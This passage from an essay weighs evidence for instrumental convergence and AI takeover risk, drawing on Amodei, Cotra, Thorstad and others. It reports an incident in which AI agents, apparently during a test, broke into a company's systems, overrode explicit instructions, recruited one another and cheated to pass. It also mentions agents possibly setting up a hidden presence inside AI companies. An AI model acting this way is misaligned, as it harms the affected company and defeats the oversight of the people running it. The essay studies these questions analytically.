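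He doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He thinks models behave unpredictably for many reasons, that some of their odd behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and that some of it will be destructive. They might seek power because they have a power-hungry persona, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything a mastermind might achieve. Such a motive would be intrinsic and would fit Pinker's account of human conquest better than Bostrom's theory.

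The incident supports part of what Amodei says, because agents with a single narrow goal wouldn't behave as these did. They helped strangers, put pressure on one another and sometimes had scruples. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another stopped a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because that would be social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access.

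Yet the same agents worked out elaborate means to an end, though their instructions had ruled out that direction. According to Cotra, they seem to have got the ideas for their projects from reading about the test, not from an instinct left over from training. A power-hungry persona would not easily explain why the agent that directed so many others lost interest in Hugging Face when it found nothing useful there. People also converge on instrumental goals despite their complicated psychology. The woman saving for her flight still wants the money, even though she has many motives besides seeing her sister.

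Amodei's argument is stronger against the claim that disaster can be shown from first principles to be inevitable, or even probable. A defender of that claim could answer that power is useful whatever a model's psychology, but this is only Goal Realization, and Amodei is disputing whether models will seek power because it is useful.

### Whether today's systems are too weak to count

Another reply to Amodei is that current systems are too weak to test the theory. If so, finding that today's models don't try to take over would be about as uninformative as finding that a nurse doesn't, because neither has a realistic chance of succeeding.

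This reply is good for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit but much weaker for Goal Pursuit, which requires only that an agent notice useful means and act on them. Agents that can run research projects for days and divide the work among hundreds of others can clearly do that. A small model answering written questions, like the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, may not be able to, so its low final score is little evidence about more capable agents.

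The reply would also become unfalsifiable if defenders counted the Hugging Face attack as confirmation but dismissed every well-behaved system as too weak. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how capable a system must be before its restraint counts against their view. Cotra comes close to doing this. She writes that within six months frontier agents will likely be able to set up a lasting hidden presence inside an AI company, and she thinks such agents would have a strong incentive to do so. If agents become able to do it without much risk and mostly don't, that should count against her view.

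### How this compares with the evidence from people

The AI cases support Goal Pursuit more than any other version. In the Hugging Face incident, agents sought knowledge, access and allies without being asked to, mostly for reasons they could state, and some gave up a means when it stopped looking useful. The incident is also evidence against two critics' claims. LeCun held that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in objectives, but the agents' instrumental goals were strong enough to override explicit instructions. Boudry held that a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from direct programming or from generations of blind selection, but the agents showed that a system can work hard for access and information without wanting either for its own sake.

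This evidence now outweighs the evidence from people for predicting what AI agents of this kind will do. Suppose the incident is three times as probable if Goal Pursuit is true of such agents as if it is false. The incident would then raise the probability of Goal Pursuit from 0.5 to 0.75. A finding about people with the same likelihood ratio, but only an even chance of applying to machines, would raise it to 0.625. These numbers are invented, and a ratio of three may be too high because the agents had such similar goals. The human evidence still has one clear advantage, which is that it shows people with very different aims wanting many of the same things.

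These cases do not, however, show Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the version of instrumental convergence that Thorstad says the fear of a takeover depends on. No agent in them tried to gain lasting control over people. The agents in the Hugging Face incident hardly thought about people. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six instances in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was happening, and very little reasoning about how to hide from people.

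Cotra still finds the incident alarming. She writes that, compared with the cheating AI systems were doing six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", because of how many agents cooperated, how long they kept at it and how ambitious their cheating was. Those are good reasons to worry about what stronger agents could do, but they don't show that such agents would want permanent control or find it worth having.

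The incident does show that these agents gave little weight to some kinds of harm. Moral concerns rarely stopped them from breaking into a company's systems, even though they stood to gain only a pass in a test. But an agent this careless about a company's property could still refuse to disempower humanity, much as a burglar may be horrified by murder. For now, presidents who could stay in office are still better evidence of what agents do when they have a real chance of lasting power over others, even though presidents are not AI systems.
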